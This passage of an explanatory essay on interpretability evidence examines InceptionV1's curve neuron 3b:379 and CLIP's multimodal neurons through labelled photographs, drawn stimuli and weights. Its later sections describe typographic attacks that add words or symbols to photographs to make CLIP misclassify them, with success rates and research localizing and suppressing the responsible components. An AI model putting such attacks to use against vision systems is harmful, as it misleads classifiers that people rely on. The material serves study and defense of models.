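Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, then labelled more than 800 images without seeing their activations. He used four groups:

| Group | What the image contains |
|---|---|
| Curve | A curve across most of the image, at an orientation similar to the one in the feature visualization |
| Imperfect curve | A similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc |
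| Unrelated | No curve |
| Opposing curve | A curve more than 45 degrees from the orientation in the feature visualization |

The groups separated well by activation, and curves dominated the strongest bins. This is good evidence that no other common kind of image excites 3b:379 as much as curves do, but weaker evidence that no rare kind does. If all 30 images sampled from a bin show curves, up to about 10% of the images at that activation could still show something else, at the 95% confidence level.

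The result is less clear when the bins are weighted by how common they are. Strong activations are so rare that they disappear from a plot of probability density, which shows how often each activation occurs. If Cammarata had labelled the whole dataset, most of the images he called curves would have activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The curve researchers described this as "perhaps more concerning" and attributed it at least partly to labelling error and the rarity of curves.

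### How much the rare activations count

The curve researchers doubted that frequency was the right way to judge importance. A neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer, and one that barely fires usually contributes little. They proposed weighting each case by its activation, which gives its contribution to the neuron's expected value, or average output. The share of that output due to images with label $L$ is

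$$\text{share}(L) = \frac{\sum_b n_b\, \bar a_b\, q_b(L)}{\sum_b n_b\, \bar a_b}.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of images in the whole dataset in bin $b$, $\bar a_b$ is their average activation after ReLU, and $q_b(L)$ is the fraction of labelled images from that bin that have label $L$.

Take an invented neuron and 10,000 crops:

| Activation | Crops | Average activation | Fraction with a curve | Crops with a curve | Total activation | Activation from curves |
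|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,900 | 0 | 2% | 178 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 1,000 | 20 | 20% | 200 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Medium | 90 | 200 | 70% | 63 | 18,000 | 12,600 |
| Strong | 10 | 600 | 100% | 10 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Crops with curves account for 51% of the neuron's activation (22,600 of 44,000 units), although by frequency it looks like a poor curve detector. Only 273 of the 1,100 crops that make it fire (about 25%) contain a curve, and 378 of the 451 crops with curves (84%) make it fire weakly or not at all. The ten strong crops make up one in a thousand crops and provide 14% of the activation.

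For the real neuron, the curve researchers found that curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the expected value. They called the measure conservative because strong activations may matter out of proportion to their size. Some layers of InceptionV1, for example, pass on only the highest of several neighbouring values, so a weak activation next to a strong one has no effect.

That argument is reasonable, but 55% is not especially high, and it includes the imperfect curves. The measure also doesn't penalize a neuron for failing to fire on a curve, so a neuron could miss most of the curves in the dataset and still score 100%. The size of an activation is only a rough guide to its effect on the network's answer. Oikarinen and Weng measured that effect directly by removing neurons.

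### Whether the neuron responds to the clock or the curve

Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most are clocks. Labelling can't show whether the neuron responds to clocks or to curved rims, because a clock belongs in the "curve" group either way. The curve researchers used attribution to find out which part of an image activated the neuron.

The pre-activation is a weighted sum, so dividing it among the earlier neurons is simple. Neuron $c$ in the previous layer, at offset $d$ from position $p$, contributes

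$$A_{k,c}(d) = w_{k,c}(d)\, a_c(p+d),$$

its activation times the weight that connects it to neuron $k$. All the contributions plus the constant $b_k$ add up to the pre-activation $z_k(p)$.

Suppose three neurons in the previous layer, mixed3a, are active on a photograph of a clock. One responds to arcs such as the clock's rim, outputs 8 and has a weight of 5, so it contributes 40. Another responds to straight lines such as the hands, outputs 6 and has a weight of −2, so it contributes −12. A third responds to small dark marks such as the numerals, outputs 10 and has a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 1. Adding a constant of −9 gives the curve neuron a pre-activation of 20. The third neuron has the largest output of the three but almost no effect on the curve neuron.

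A photograph produces far too many contributions to read as a list, so the curve researchers turned each photograph's contributions into a picture. They used feature visualization to make an image that excites the neurons of mixed3a in proportion to the absolute values of their contributions, so it includes features that inhibited 3b:379 as well as features that excited it. The pictures showed curves, and the researchers concluded that the curves in the photographs were making the neuron fire.

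This method gives stronger evidence than the photographs alone, because it uses the weights that connect the neurons. But because it takes absolute values, the picture doesn't show whether a given curve raised or lowered the activation. The method also goes back only one layer. If the "arc" neuron in mixed3a were really responding to clock faces, its contribution would be just as large, and the picture might still look like an arc because it relies on a feature visualization of that neuron.

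The formula may also be an approximation. The curve researchers treated the pre-activation of a mixed3b neuron as a weighted sum of mixed3a activations. But the curve neurons are in the five-by-five branch of mixed3b, where a small intermediate layer first compresses the output of mixed3a. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains that the group usually skips such layers by multiplying the weights on either side and ignoring the nonlinear step between them, or replacing it with a linear one. The paper also gives an example where this kind of shortcut fails. Neuron 3b:345 detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on, so fine texture excites it in some contexts and inhibits it in others. When the researchers multiplied the weights through the intermediate layer, the two effects cancelled out, and fine texture seemed to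 have no influence. There is no particular sign of this problem in 3b:379, but the attribution pictures can't rule it out.

A more direct test is to show the neuron a curve with no clock around it, as the researchers did with rendered curves.

### How much labelling error can explain

The curve researchers cited labelling error to explain two results, but the results require opposite mistakes. Many images labelled as curves did not make 3b:379 fire, which labelling error would explain if Cammarata had seen curves that weren't there. Images not labelled as curves still accounted for 45% of the neuron's expected value, which labelling error would explain if he had missed curves that were there.

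Labelling error is a good explanation for the apparent curves that didn't make the neuron fire, because there are so many non-firing images that even a tiny error rate produces a lot of false curves. In the invented example, a labeller who wrongly sees a curve in 2% of non-firing crops would produce all 178 of the neuron's apparent misses. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, give some idea of realistic error rates. They hired nine people per image through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label 300 images for each of five neurons with clear subjects, such as lizards. Individual answers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if 10 images in 1,000 contain the subject, a labeller will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. A careful researcher probably makes fewer mistakes than a crowd worker, but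 judging the angle of a faint arc is harder than spotting a lizard.

The 45% of activation from images not labelled as curves is harder to explain away. For labelling error to account for all of it, Cammarata would have had to miss curves in images that produced nearly half of the neuron's output. But after looking at hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a subtle curve was real. When the researchers made attribution pictures for images that excited the neuron but that he had not labelled as curves, they found subtle curves in many of the images. They suggested that in these cases 3b:379 is "a superhuman curve detector".

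This check is somewhat circular, because the researchers used the neuron's own inputs to correct the labels they were testing it against. Any image that excites 3b:379 through the curve-like neurons of mixed3a will produce a picture with curves in it. If the neuron misfired because those earlier neurons responded to a patch of noise, the picture would probably look much the same.

New labellers could test for labelling error without relying on the neuron. They could take the images that Cammarata labelled "unrelated", mix those that excited the neuron with those that didn't, and search all of them for faint curves. Labelling error would be a good explanation if they found many more curves in the images that excited the neuron, but not if they found equally many in both groups.

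The curve researchers also acknowledged that noisy images may sometimes make the neuron misfire. Probably both happen. Misfires would amount to a second function only if the images causing them had something in common, and the researchers found no such pattern. The labelled photographs therefore support the claim that any other function is minor, but not the claim that 3b:379 fires only for curves.

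### Three neurons in CLIP

Goh and colleagues applied the same procedure to three neurons in CLIP, and Cammarata again did the labelling. They measured activations in standard deviations from zero, since the raw numbers have an arbitrary scale. Strong activations are much more common in these neurons than a bell curve would predict. The neurons reach 30 standard deviations, which would essentially never happen if their activations followed a bell curve.

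For the Donald Trump neuron, Cammarata labelled about 650 images. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. These included photographs, caricatures and effigies, and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The neuron fired more weakly for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

Images related to Black and gay rights consistently gave strong negative values, but the sample contained only four of them, so the researchers searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each without looking at the activations. Most fell roughly between −3 and −6 standard deviations. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., gave −4 or lower, while a photograph of several Black teenagers raising their fists gave −2.5.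 These values show which subjects lower the Trump neuron's value before ReLU, which may be useful for finding bias. But ReLU turns them all into zero, so the later parts of the network can't distinguish −3 from −6.

A second search started from named people instead of activations. The researchers searched for photographs of eleven people, including Trump, Pence, Hillary Clinton and Steve Jobs, "giving a speech at a microphone", and kept only those that clearly showed the person's face. The neuron generally responded more strongly to people who were, by informal judgment, more closely associated with Trump. Using the same setting for everyone was sensible, because otherwise the neuron might have been responding to podiums. But image searches tend to return famous and typical pictures, and a photograph of a politician speaking may include campaign signs. Goh and colleagues acknowledged that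 images collected this way might not be representative.

The mental-illness neuron changes more gradually across its range. Its strongest activations come from images of words such as "depression", "anxiety", "therapy" and "psycho". It fires more weakly for pictures of drugs, sad or stressed faces and the names of negative emotions. Sports, exercise and music events give the strongest negative values. The label "mental illness" describes the top of the range well, but "distress" would fit more of the images that make the neuron fire. Neither label is wrong, but someone who saw only the top images would be more likely to choose "mental illness".

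### A change of subject in the middle of the range

The third neuron responds to part of Africa, and its top images are misleading. Cammarata labelled more than 400 images. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national associations, including maps, television networks and mobile phone companies. The medium activations, which are much more common, were mostly related to ethnicity. Goh and colleagues said it was the first neuron they had studied closely in which medium and strong activations differed so distinctly.

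"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" suggests a plausible reason. Almost any photograph of a person gives some information about ethnicity, but that is only weak evidence about where the photograph comes from. Flags are much rarer but give much stronger evidence. A neuron that adds up evidence for a region would therefore respond moderately to many faces and strongly to a few flags.

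The change from national symbols to ethnicity is much better supported than the neuron's precise region. Goh and colleagues call it the East Africa neuron in their text, but the caption of their plot says it responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa. They also looked at two other Africa neurons and said that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences between them.

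This neuron's feature visualization could easily mislead, even though nobody altered the neuron to deceive anyone. The visualization will tend to show the flags and names that activate the neuron most, and the most activating photographs will show the same things. Someone checking CLIP for racial bias could look at both, decide that the neuron detects national symbols, and not examine it further. For illustration, suppose a flag produces an activation of 30 and appears in one image in 10,000, while a face produces an activation of 8 and appears in one image in 100. Flags then add 0.003 to the neuron's average activation and faces add 0.08, about 27 times as much.

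A visualization steered toward faces might reveal the response to ethnicity, but only if the researcher thought to make one, and it would not show how common the response was. Sampling photographs across the full range of activation shows both the response and how common it is, even if no one suspected it beforehand.

The Africa neuron is probably not an isolated case, though the examples from other studies don't establish how common such neurons are. Oikarinen and Weng describe neuron 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50, which responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that the best explanation of a neuron often changes with the activation threshold. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*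 (2024) gives an example of a model with a known bias that images from the middle of the activation range revealed but the most activating images did not.

### What the plots measure

Each plot shows the share of images at a given activation that belong to a category, which Goh and colleagues call precision. Recall is the share of images in a category that make the neuron fire. A neuron that fires for one in a hundred photographs of Trump, and for nothing else, has perfect precision but very low recall.

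Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "precision" and "recall" the other way round because they treat an explanation as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. Their "recall" is what Goh and colleagues call "precision". This section follows Goh and colleagues' usage.

The measure can't distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give the example of a neuron that fires for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" describes every image that makes it fire, but so does "animal". Recall fails on labels that are too narrow, because every dog makes the neuron fire and so "dog" scores as well as "pet". A score that penalizes both mistakes would pick out "pet". One such score is the number of images that both fit the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one.

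Sampling the full range gives some protection against labels that are too broad. The bear, monkey and flamingo would appear in the bins where the neuron doesn't fire, showing that "animal" was wrong. The opposing curves likewise showed that "curve" without an orientation was too broad for 3b:379. But this works only if the category is common enough to appear in the sample. Most images have activations near zero, so a sample of them is unlikely to include the examples of a rare category that the neuron misses.

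Recall is also very sensitive to labelling error. In the invented table, 273 of the 451 crops with curves make the neuron fire, so recall is 61%. If the 178 curves among the non-firing crops are all labelling mistakes, which would take an error rate of only 2%, recall is 100%. The curve researchers therefore decided not to publish a precision-recall curve.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues have since made it more practical to measure both kinds of mistake. They calculate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the labelled subject across a whole dataset. Having three people label every image would cost around $600 for a single neuron and explanation, so they have people label mainly the images that affect the result most, and then correct for having chosen those images more often. They also account for each person's error rate when combining several people's answers.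 These two changes cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

The main weakness of the original plots is that all four depend on Cammarata's judgement, so more labellers would help. Hiding the activations kept him from adjusting a label to match a number, but it didn't hide what the researchers expected to find. For example, he could easily guess that a photograph of Trump would activate the Trump neuron. Goh and colleagues also say that the labeller chose the categories with the hypothesis about the neuron in mind, so an unexpected pattern could end up scattered among them or in a catch-all group. Two of the categories for 3b:379 required a curve similar to the one in the feature visualization, which makes the agreement between those photographs and the visualization less independent than it looks. In a better test, one group of people would describe the images in each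 bin without knowing the hypothesis, and another group would use those descriptions to label new images.

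## Testing with drawn curves, printed words and edited images

An experimenter who draws the test image can change one property and keep the others fixed, whereas a photograph of a clock shows the curved rim together with the rest of the clock. If the experimenter rotates an arc by 40 degrees without changing its radius, thickness or colour, and the neuron stops firing, the rotation must be the cause. The curve researchers tested their neurons this way with drawn arcs and angles, while Goh and colleagues used pictures of printed words, world maps and photographs with text added. Because the experimenter decides what to draw, these tests work well for checking a suspected response but poorly for finding unexpected ones.

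### Rotating a photograph

The curve researchers first took photographs that made one curve neuron fire, rotated them, and recorded how all ten curve neurons responded at each angle. They called the plot of these responses a joint tuning curve. Each neuron's activation forms a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stops firing, another starts.

Rotating a photograph mainly tests the family claim. It also supports the view that the ten neurons detect the same feature at different angles, because a single photograph can excite one neuron after another as it turns. If one neuron responded to the rims of plates and its neighbour to the backs of animals, rotating a photograph of a plate would not excite the first and then the second.

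Rotation doesn't isolate the curve, though. A wheel's spokes turn along with its rim, so the test shows that the orientation of something in the photograph matters, but not which thing. Photographs also allow few other changes, because doubling the radius of a plate's rim, for example, enlarges the pattern on the plate too.

### Arcs of many radii and orientations

The curve-detector researchers wrote a program that draws curves with a chosen radius and orientation. They showed 3b:379 a grid of these curves and displayed its activations as a heat map. The curves that produced the strongest activations resembled the one in its feature visualization in both orientation and curvature. Some raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset.

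The drawn-curve experiment is probably the most direct evidence for the causality claim. The drawings contain no clocks or fur, so the neuron can fire without either. It also responded to curves with a wide range of radii, which supports generality.

The area of strong activation on the heat map is a triangle, wide for tightly curved arcs and narrow for nearly straight ones. The researchers' explanation is that a more sharply curved line contains more orientations. An arc of length $L$ and radius $r$ turns through $L/r$ radians from one end to the other. If the neuron fires whenever some part of the arc runs in its preferred direction $\theta_0$, then an arc whose midpoint runs in direction $\theta$ will excite it as long as

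$$|\theta - \theta_0| \le \frac{L}{2r}.$$

The range of orientations that excite the neuron is therefore $L/r$ wide. For an arc 100 pixels long, that is about 95 degrees at a radius of 60 pixels but only 19 degrees at a radius of 300, so a single figure for a curve neuron's orientation selectivity means little without the radius.

The triangle was also streaky. Within it, a change in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers concluded that curve detectors are "fragile and non-robust". They found the same problem in other families of neurons, as early as the edge detectors in the network's second layer. They had varied only two properties of a drawing, and they expected that someone who could change every pixel could find worse failures.

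The neuron responds to a wide variety of curves overall, but its fragility limits the generality claim, because two nearly identical curves can produce quite different responses. The fragility also affects how much a drawn stimulus can prove. A single arc per orientation could easily land on a streak and produce a response that similar arcs don't, so a tester needs a fine grid of drawings or an average over many slightly different ones.

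The researchers also varied colour and whether the shape was filled in. Their tests with photographs had suggested that these properties hardly matter, and the drawings confirmed it. The neurons' feature visualizations show opposite colours on the two sides of each arc. The neurons may respond more strongly to that contrast, but these results show that they don't depend on it.

### Turning angles into curves

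Straight edges at the right orientation partly excite the curve neurons, and the researchers described an edge as a curve of infinite radius. A sceptic could say that the neurons respond to any contour with the right orientation, curved or straight.

To test this, the researchers replaced the arcs with angles, each made of two straight arms. On the heat map, the activations formed two lines, each marking the orientations at which one arm is tangent to the neuron's preferred curve. The activations were strongest where the two lines touch, which is where the whole angle most resembles that curve.

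They then drew a series of shapes that gradually changed from angles into arcs. The strongest response rose at every stage, and the space between the two lines in the heat map filled in to form the familiar triangle. The steady rise is good evidence that curvature itself excites the neuron, because rounding the corner should have made little difference to the peak response if only orientation mattered.

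This experiment provides evidence about purity as well as causality, but only for shapes similar to curves. The researchers couldn't draw every possible shape, so they chose angles as a good test case. These drawings couldn't reveal a response to fur or basketwork, and the photographs sampled across the neuron's range remain better evidence against such a response.

### Drawn shapes can suggest the wrong feature

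Neuroscientists had already run a similar experiment on AlexNet, an older image-classification network. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed it shapes that earlier researchers had used to study V4, an area in the middle of the macaque visual system. There were 51 simple outlines at up to eight rotations each, which made 362 images. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's boundary. A standard model describes this with two bell curves multiplied together:

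$$R(a, c) = k\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right).$$

$a$ is the direction of a boundary point from the centre of the shape, $c$ is the curvature there, and $k$ is a scaling constant. The neuron responds most strongly to direction $\mu_a$ and curvature $\mu_c$, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ set how far a shape can depart from these values.

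Many AlexNet units fitted the model about as well as good examples of V4 neurons. Pospisil and colleagues added two controls that anyone using drawn stimuli could copy. In a network with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the model, and none reached the top of the range found in the trained network. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of units fell below a correlation of 0.07, a level that 99% had exceeded before shuffling. So the good fits come largely from training, and the model can't fit just any set of responses.

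A good fit to the model did not always show what a unit preferred. One unit in AlexNet's second convolutional layer had a correlation of 0.78 with the model and seemed to prefer shapes with a sharp point at the upper left. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but it responded to different shapes, and the correlation with its earlier responses was near zero. In photographs, it responded best to lines at one orientation, and only the pointed shapes in the set happened to contain long lines at that orientation. In the next three layers, units that fitted the model responded more often to real parts of object boundaries, such as the lower edge of a dog's pale paw.

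This suggests also testing 3b:379 with curves drawn off-centre. The curve neurons repeat their calculation across the image, but a curve can still be off-centre within the window each copy covers. The grid of drawn curves varied only radius and orientation, so it doesn't establish whether the neuron still prefers the same curves when they move within that window.

Neuron 4a:406 in InceptionV1, one layer after the curve family, shows the same problem. On drawn curves, it looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with confusing weaker responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans viewed from an angle. The curve researchers decided it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and admitted that this was a judgement call. They could have kept the label "impure curve detector" if they had looked only at the drawings.

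### Gaps in the family

If the ten curve detectors were spread evenly over 360 degrees, they would be 36 degrees apart. To see their actual spacing, the curve researchers plotted the neurons' responses to drawn curves around a circle. In this plot, which they called a radial tuning curve, the direction gives the curve's orientation and the distance from the centre gives the activation.

The plots look cleaner in mixed3b than in the two layers before it. Curve neurons in those earlier layers also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, while the ten in mixed3b don't. But the mixed3b plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations and help cover the orientations the ten miss. This weakens the family claim as they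 stated it, because the coverage then depends on neurons that are outside the family and fail the purity test.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton looked for the missing orientations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. It approximates the list of activations $x$ as

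$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a pattern across many neurons, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that pattern is present, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers call each pattern a feature. Gorton trained one on the branch of mixed3b that contains the curve neurons, then tested its features with the same kind of drawn curves that the 2020 study had used.

Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others filled several of the gaps between the orientations those neurons cover. The double curve neuron 3b:359 split mainly into three features, one for each of its two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once. As the penalty increased, the highest activation of the double feature fell, while those of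 the two single-orientation features rose.

The family claim is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete, for the ten neurons, but the evidence still fits a looser version, that the layer as a whole represents most orientations. The split between single and double curves is weaker evidence than the filled gaps because it depends partly on a setting the experimenter chooses. Gorton described the work as a very early report of examples and did not try to show systematically how typical they were.

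### Curves in a different kind of network

If curve detectors appeared only in InceptionV1, they might be a quirk of its design. The curve researchers reported that every vision model they had studied in detail had them, but those models had a lot in common. Vision transformers, by contrast, cut an image into square patches and pass information among them, instead of sliding small windows across the whole picture.

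In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. They found curve detectors in the second layer of a transformer trained to classify images. To test these detectors, they drew images with a curve in every patch and varied the angle and curvature. Each detector responded to a specific angle, and together they covered the full range.

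This makes it more plausible that curves are a useful intermediate step for image recognition in general. It gives less support to claims about how broadly each detector responds, because Kim and colleagues plotted only maximum activations. For each image, they took a feature's highest activation over all patches, then took the highest of those values over all images with curves at the same angle. A feature that fires for one curvature in one patch would get the same score as a feature that fires for every curvature everywhere. The plots also wouldn't show any fragility like that seen in 3b:379.

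The curves' placement may also matter. The same study describes a corner detector in the transformer's first layer that fires only when no patch boundary splits the corner. A natural next test would use curves that cross patch boundaries.

### Words as pictures

Simple shapes work less well as test images for deeper layers of a network. In AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues took the units that most resembled curvature-tuned V4 neurons and compared each unit's response to its best photograph with its response to its best drawn shape. The response to the photograph was about twice as large in the second to fourth layers, and more than eight times as large in the last layer. The CLIP neurons are near the end of their network and respond to things like people and moods, which no one can draw as a two-parameter family of shapes.

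Printed words are the nearest equivalent to drawn curves, because an experimenter can change only the word and keep the font, size and background the same. Goh and colleagues did this with English dictionary words. Their happiness neuron fires strongly for both a picture of the word "joy" and a photograph of a smile. The two images have almost nothing in common visually, so the neuron's response is hard to explain without their shared subject.

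When a neuron responds to a word, the main alternative to a response to meaning is a response to spelling. Some CLIP neurons do respond to letters. One responds to words ending in "-ing", roughly according to how many letters would have to change to produce that ending, and it still responds when the text is rotated or resized. Another responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. A single matching word is therefore weak evidence that a neuron responds to meaning, and several words with the same meaning but different spellings are much stronger evidence. The yellow neuron fires for "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". A "positivity" neuron fires for "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although the CLIP team had filtered the training data to be English. The researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

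The network as a whole seems to mix meaning and spelling. Goh and colleagues searched for the words that, when shown as images of text, produce activations most like those for "France". The results included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs".

Pictures of words share a look as well, and the researchers had to remove its effect before comparing them. For each word $w$, they took the list of activations $v(w)$ and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words:

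$$e(w) = v(w) - \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{w'} v(w').$$

Without this subtraction, the pictures of "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, on a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Most of that came from black text on a white background, which any two words would share, so it is little evidence of a prejudiced association. After the subtraction, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still had a similarity of 0.52, the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror", which is real evidence of one.

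Goh and colleagues also used word responses to quickly count the neurons that respond to regions of the world. For 64 neurons in RN50x4 (2.5%), the five words that produced the strongest responses were all geographic. This count misses neurons that respond to less obviously geographic words, such as a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey". Allowing for these, they estimated that about 4% of neurons are regional, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

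### Maps

In a second test of the region neurons, the researchers used an unlabelled world map, where the drawing style and colours stay constant while the place varies. The larger region neurons fired selectively for the right part of the world. Their responses seemed strongest near distinctive coastlines, such as the Gulf of Guinea for Africa and the Cape York Peninsula for Australia.

Some neurons also responded to maps in unexpected ways. An entrepreneurship neuron fired for California, a cold neuron for the Arctic, and an immigration neuron for Latin America. These responses are weak, and with thousands of neurons and many places on a map, some will match a stereotype by chance. Before calling a neuron regional, Goh and colleagues considered it important to check that it fires for the same region on several different maps and responds to the names of countries or cities there.

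These checks complement each other. A neuron that responds by accident to the shape of one coastline on one map probably won't respond to a map in another style, and there is no reason to expect it to respond to the printed name of a city. Nor is there reason to expect a neuron that responds to a name through an accidental match in spelling to respond to a map. However, the angel neuron might well pass both checks, since it fires for "Los Angeles" and for California on a map. It may have acquired both responses through the city's name, and calling it a California neuron would miss its main subject.

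In either test, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Neurons for small places such as New York may not fire on a map of the whole world. The general United States neuron usually doesn't fire for the names of American cities, apparently because more specific neurons, such as one for the West Coast, fire instead.

### Adding text to photographs

If written words excite the same neurons as the things they name, adding a word to a photograph might change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. They first stuck handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed the classification, and then automated the test to measure how often the attack works.

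In the CLIP study, researchers placed a piece of text in the same font and at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. An attack succeeded if it changed CLIP's top choice to the intended category. The classifier was a linear probe with a separate weighted sum for each category, and it classified 74.2% of images correctly without added text.

| Added text | Intended category | Pixels changed, on average | Success rate |
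|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The added text must be pushing the classification towards one category in particular, because hiding part of the photograph can't explain these figures. Hiding part of it might lead to many different mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why it should make the model classify more than a third of unrelated photographs as piggy banks.

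The rates aren't typical of words in general, and an average over randomly chosen words could be much lower. The researchers found some attacks, including the ones for waste containers, Siamese cats and piggy banks, by looking through neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. They found others, such as "shark" and "pizza", by searching the category names for short ones that worked well.

The weakness persists in models newer than the 2021 ones. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, which tested 99 vision-language models. Their accuracy fell by 26% on average when the images contained misleading text.

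### Whether one neuron carries the effect

The results of the attacks are consistent with what the neurons respond to. Neuron 1330, which the researchers called the finance neuron, responds to both piggy banks and a string of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to images led the model to classify them as piggy banks. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, the announcement that accompanied the study, goes further and attributes the error to the neuron, saying that the attack fools the model into classifying a dog as a piggy bank by "forcing the finance neuron to fire".

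The experiment doesn't establish that. Dollar signs on a photograph can change any neuron that responds to text, money, shops or price tags, and the probe adds up all the changes. If $u_k$ is the probe's weight from activation $k$ to the piggy-bank score $s$, then

$$\Delta s = \sum_k u_k\, \Delta a_k,$$

where $\Delta a_k$ is the change that the text causes in activation $k$. Say the score rises by 10, with 3 of that coming from the finance neuron and 7 from dozens of others. The attack would succeed, and the finance neuron would have helped, but the same attack might well have worked without it.

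The successful prediction is also weak evidence that a single neuron links dollar signs to piggy banks. If CLIP connects written text with related objects, we would expect adding dollar signs to an image to make it more likely to choose the label "piggy bank", whether the connection runs through one neuron or hundreds. The idea for the attacks also came only partly from studying neurons. According to the contribution notes of Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and proposed the attacks once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify images.

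Newer research on CLIP models built as vision transformers has traced the effect to groups of components. In these models, an extra slot called the class token gathers information about the whole image, and parts of each layer called attention heads control which image patches that information comes from. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added wrong labels to photographs and trained linear probes at every layer to identify either the object or the added word from the class token. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the end, the probes could identify the word with more than 99% accuracy.

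To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches went there. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the network. The researchers then removed selected heads, at most 10.1% of the total, from the class token's calculation. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, this raised accuracy on photographs with misleading text by up to about 22 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. Across all the image collections tested, the gains reached 31 points, and the largest loss of ordinary accuracy was 1.74 points. When they adjusted how much the selected heads attended to the patches, the attacks became weaker with less attention and stronger with more.

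Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They split each head's output into features, using a method related to sparse autoencoders, and collected the images that activate each feature. Images that activate an object feature tend to look alike, while those that activate a text feature may have only the writing in common. They therefore chose heads dominated by text features as candidates. Turning those heads' attention away from the image patches improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models, while reducing accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%.

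These groups are small partly because of how the researchers searched for them. Hufe and colleagues stopped adding heads once ordinary accuracy had dropped by a set amount or too many heads in a row had failed to help, so other heads may also carry some information about the text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) explicitly searches for the smallest possible set of components. But both sets of experiments make it unlikely that a single component accounts for the weakness in these models.

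Editing a few neurons can also stop typographic attacks when those neurons have nothing to do with reading, so stopping the attacks this way doesn't show that the neurons read words. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), researchers changed about 0.02% of CLIP's neurons and prevented the attacks about as well as by blanking out the text, which had cut the success rate from 50.5% to 7.6%. These neurons normally produce unusually large activations at a few image patches. The researchers located the text with separate software and moved the large activations onto it, which hid the text from the rest of the network.

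None of this settles the question for neuron 1330. RN50x4 is mostly convolutional, so it has no comparable series of attention heads across its layers. Even in a transformer, heads that copy text into the class token could pass it to a concept neuron that does much of the remaining processing. A direct test would add the dollar signs to photographs while holding neuron 1330 at the value it had without them, then count how many photographs the model still classifies as piggy banks.

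## Reading the weights into and out of a neuron

Photographs and drawings show what a neuron responds to. To learn how it produces that response, researchers can look at the weights. Olah and colleagues made three arguments from the weights: one from those leading into the curve neurons, one from those leading out, and one from rebuilding the neurons by hand.

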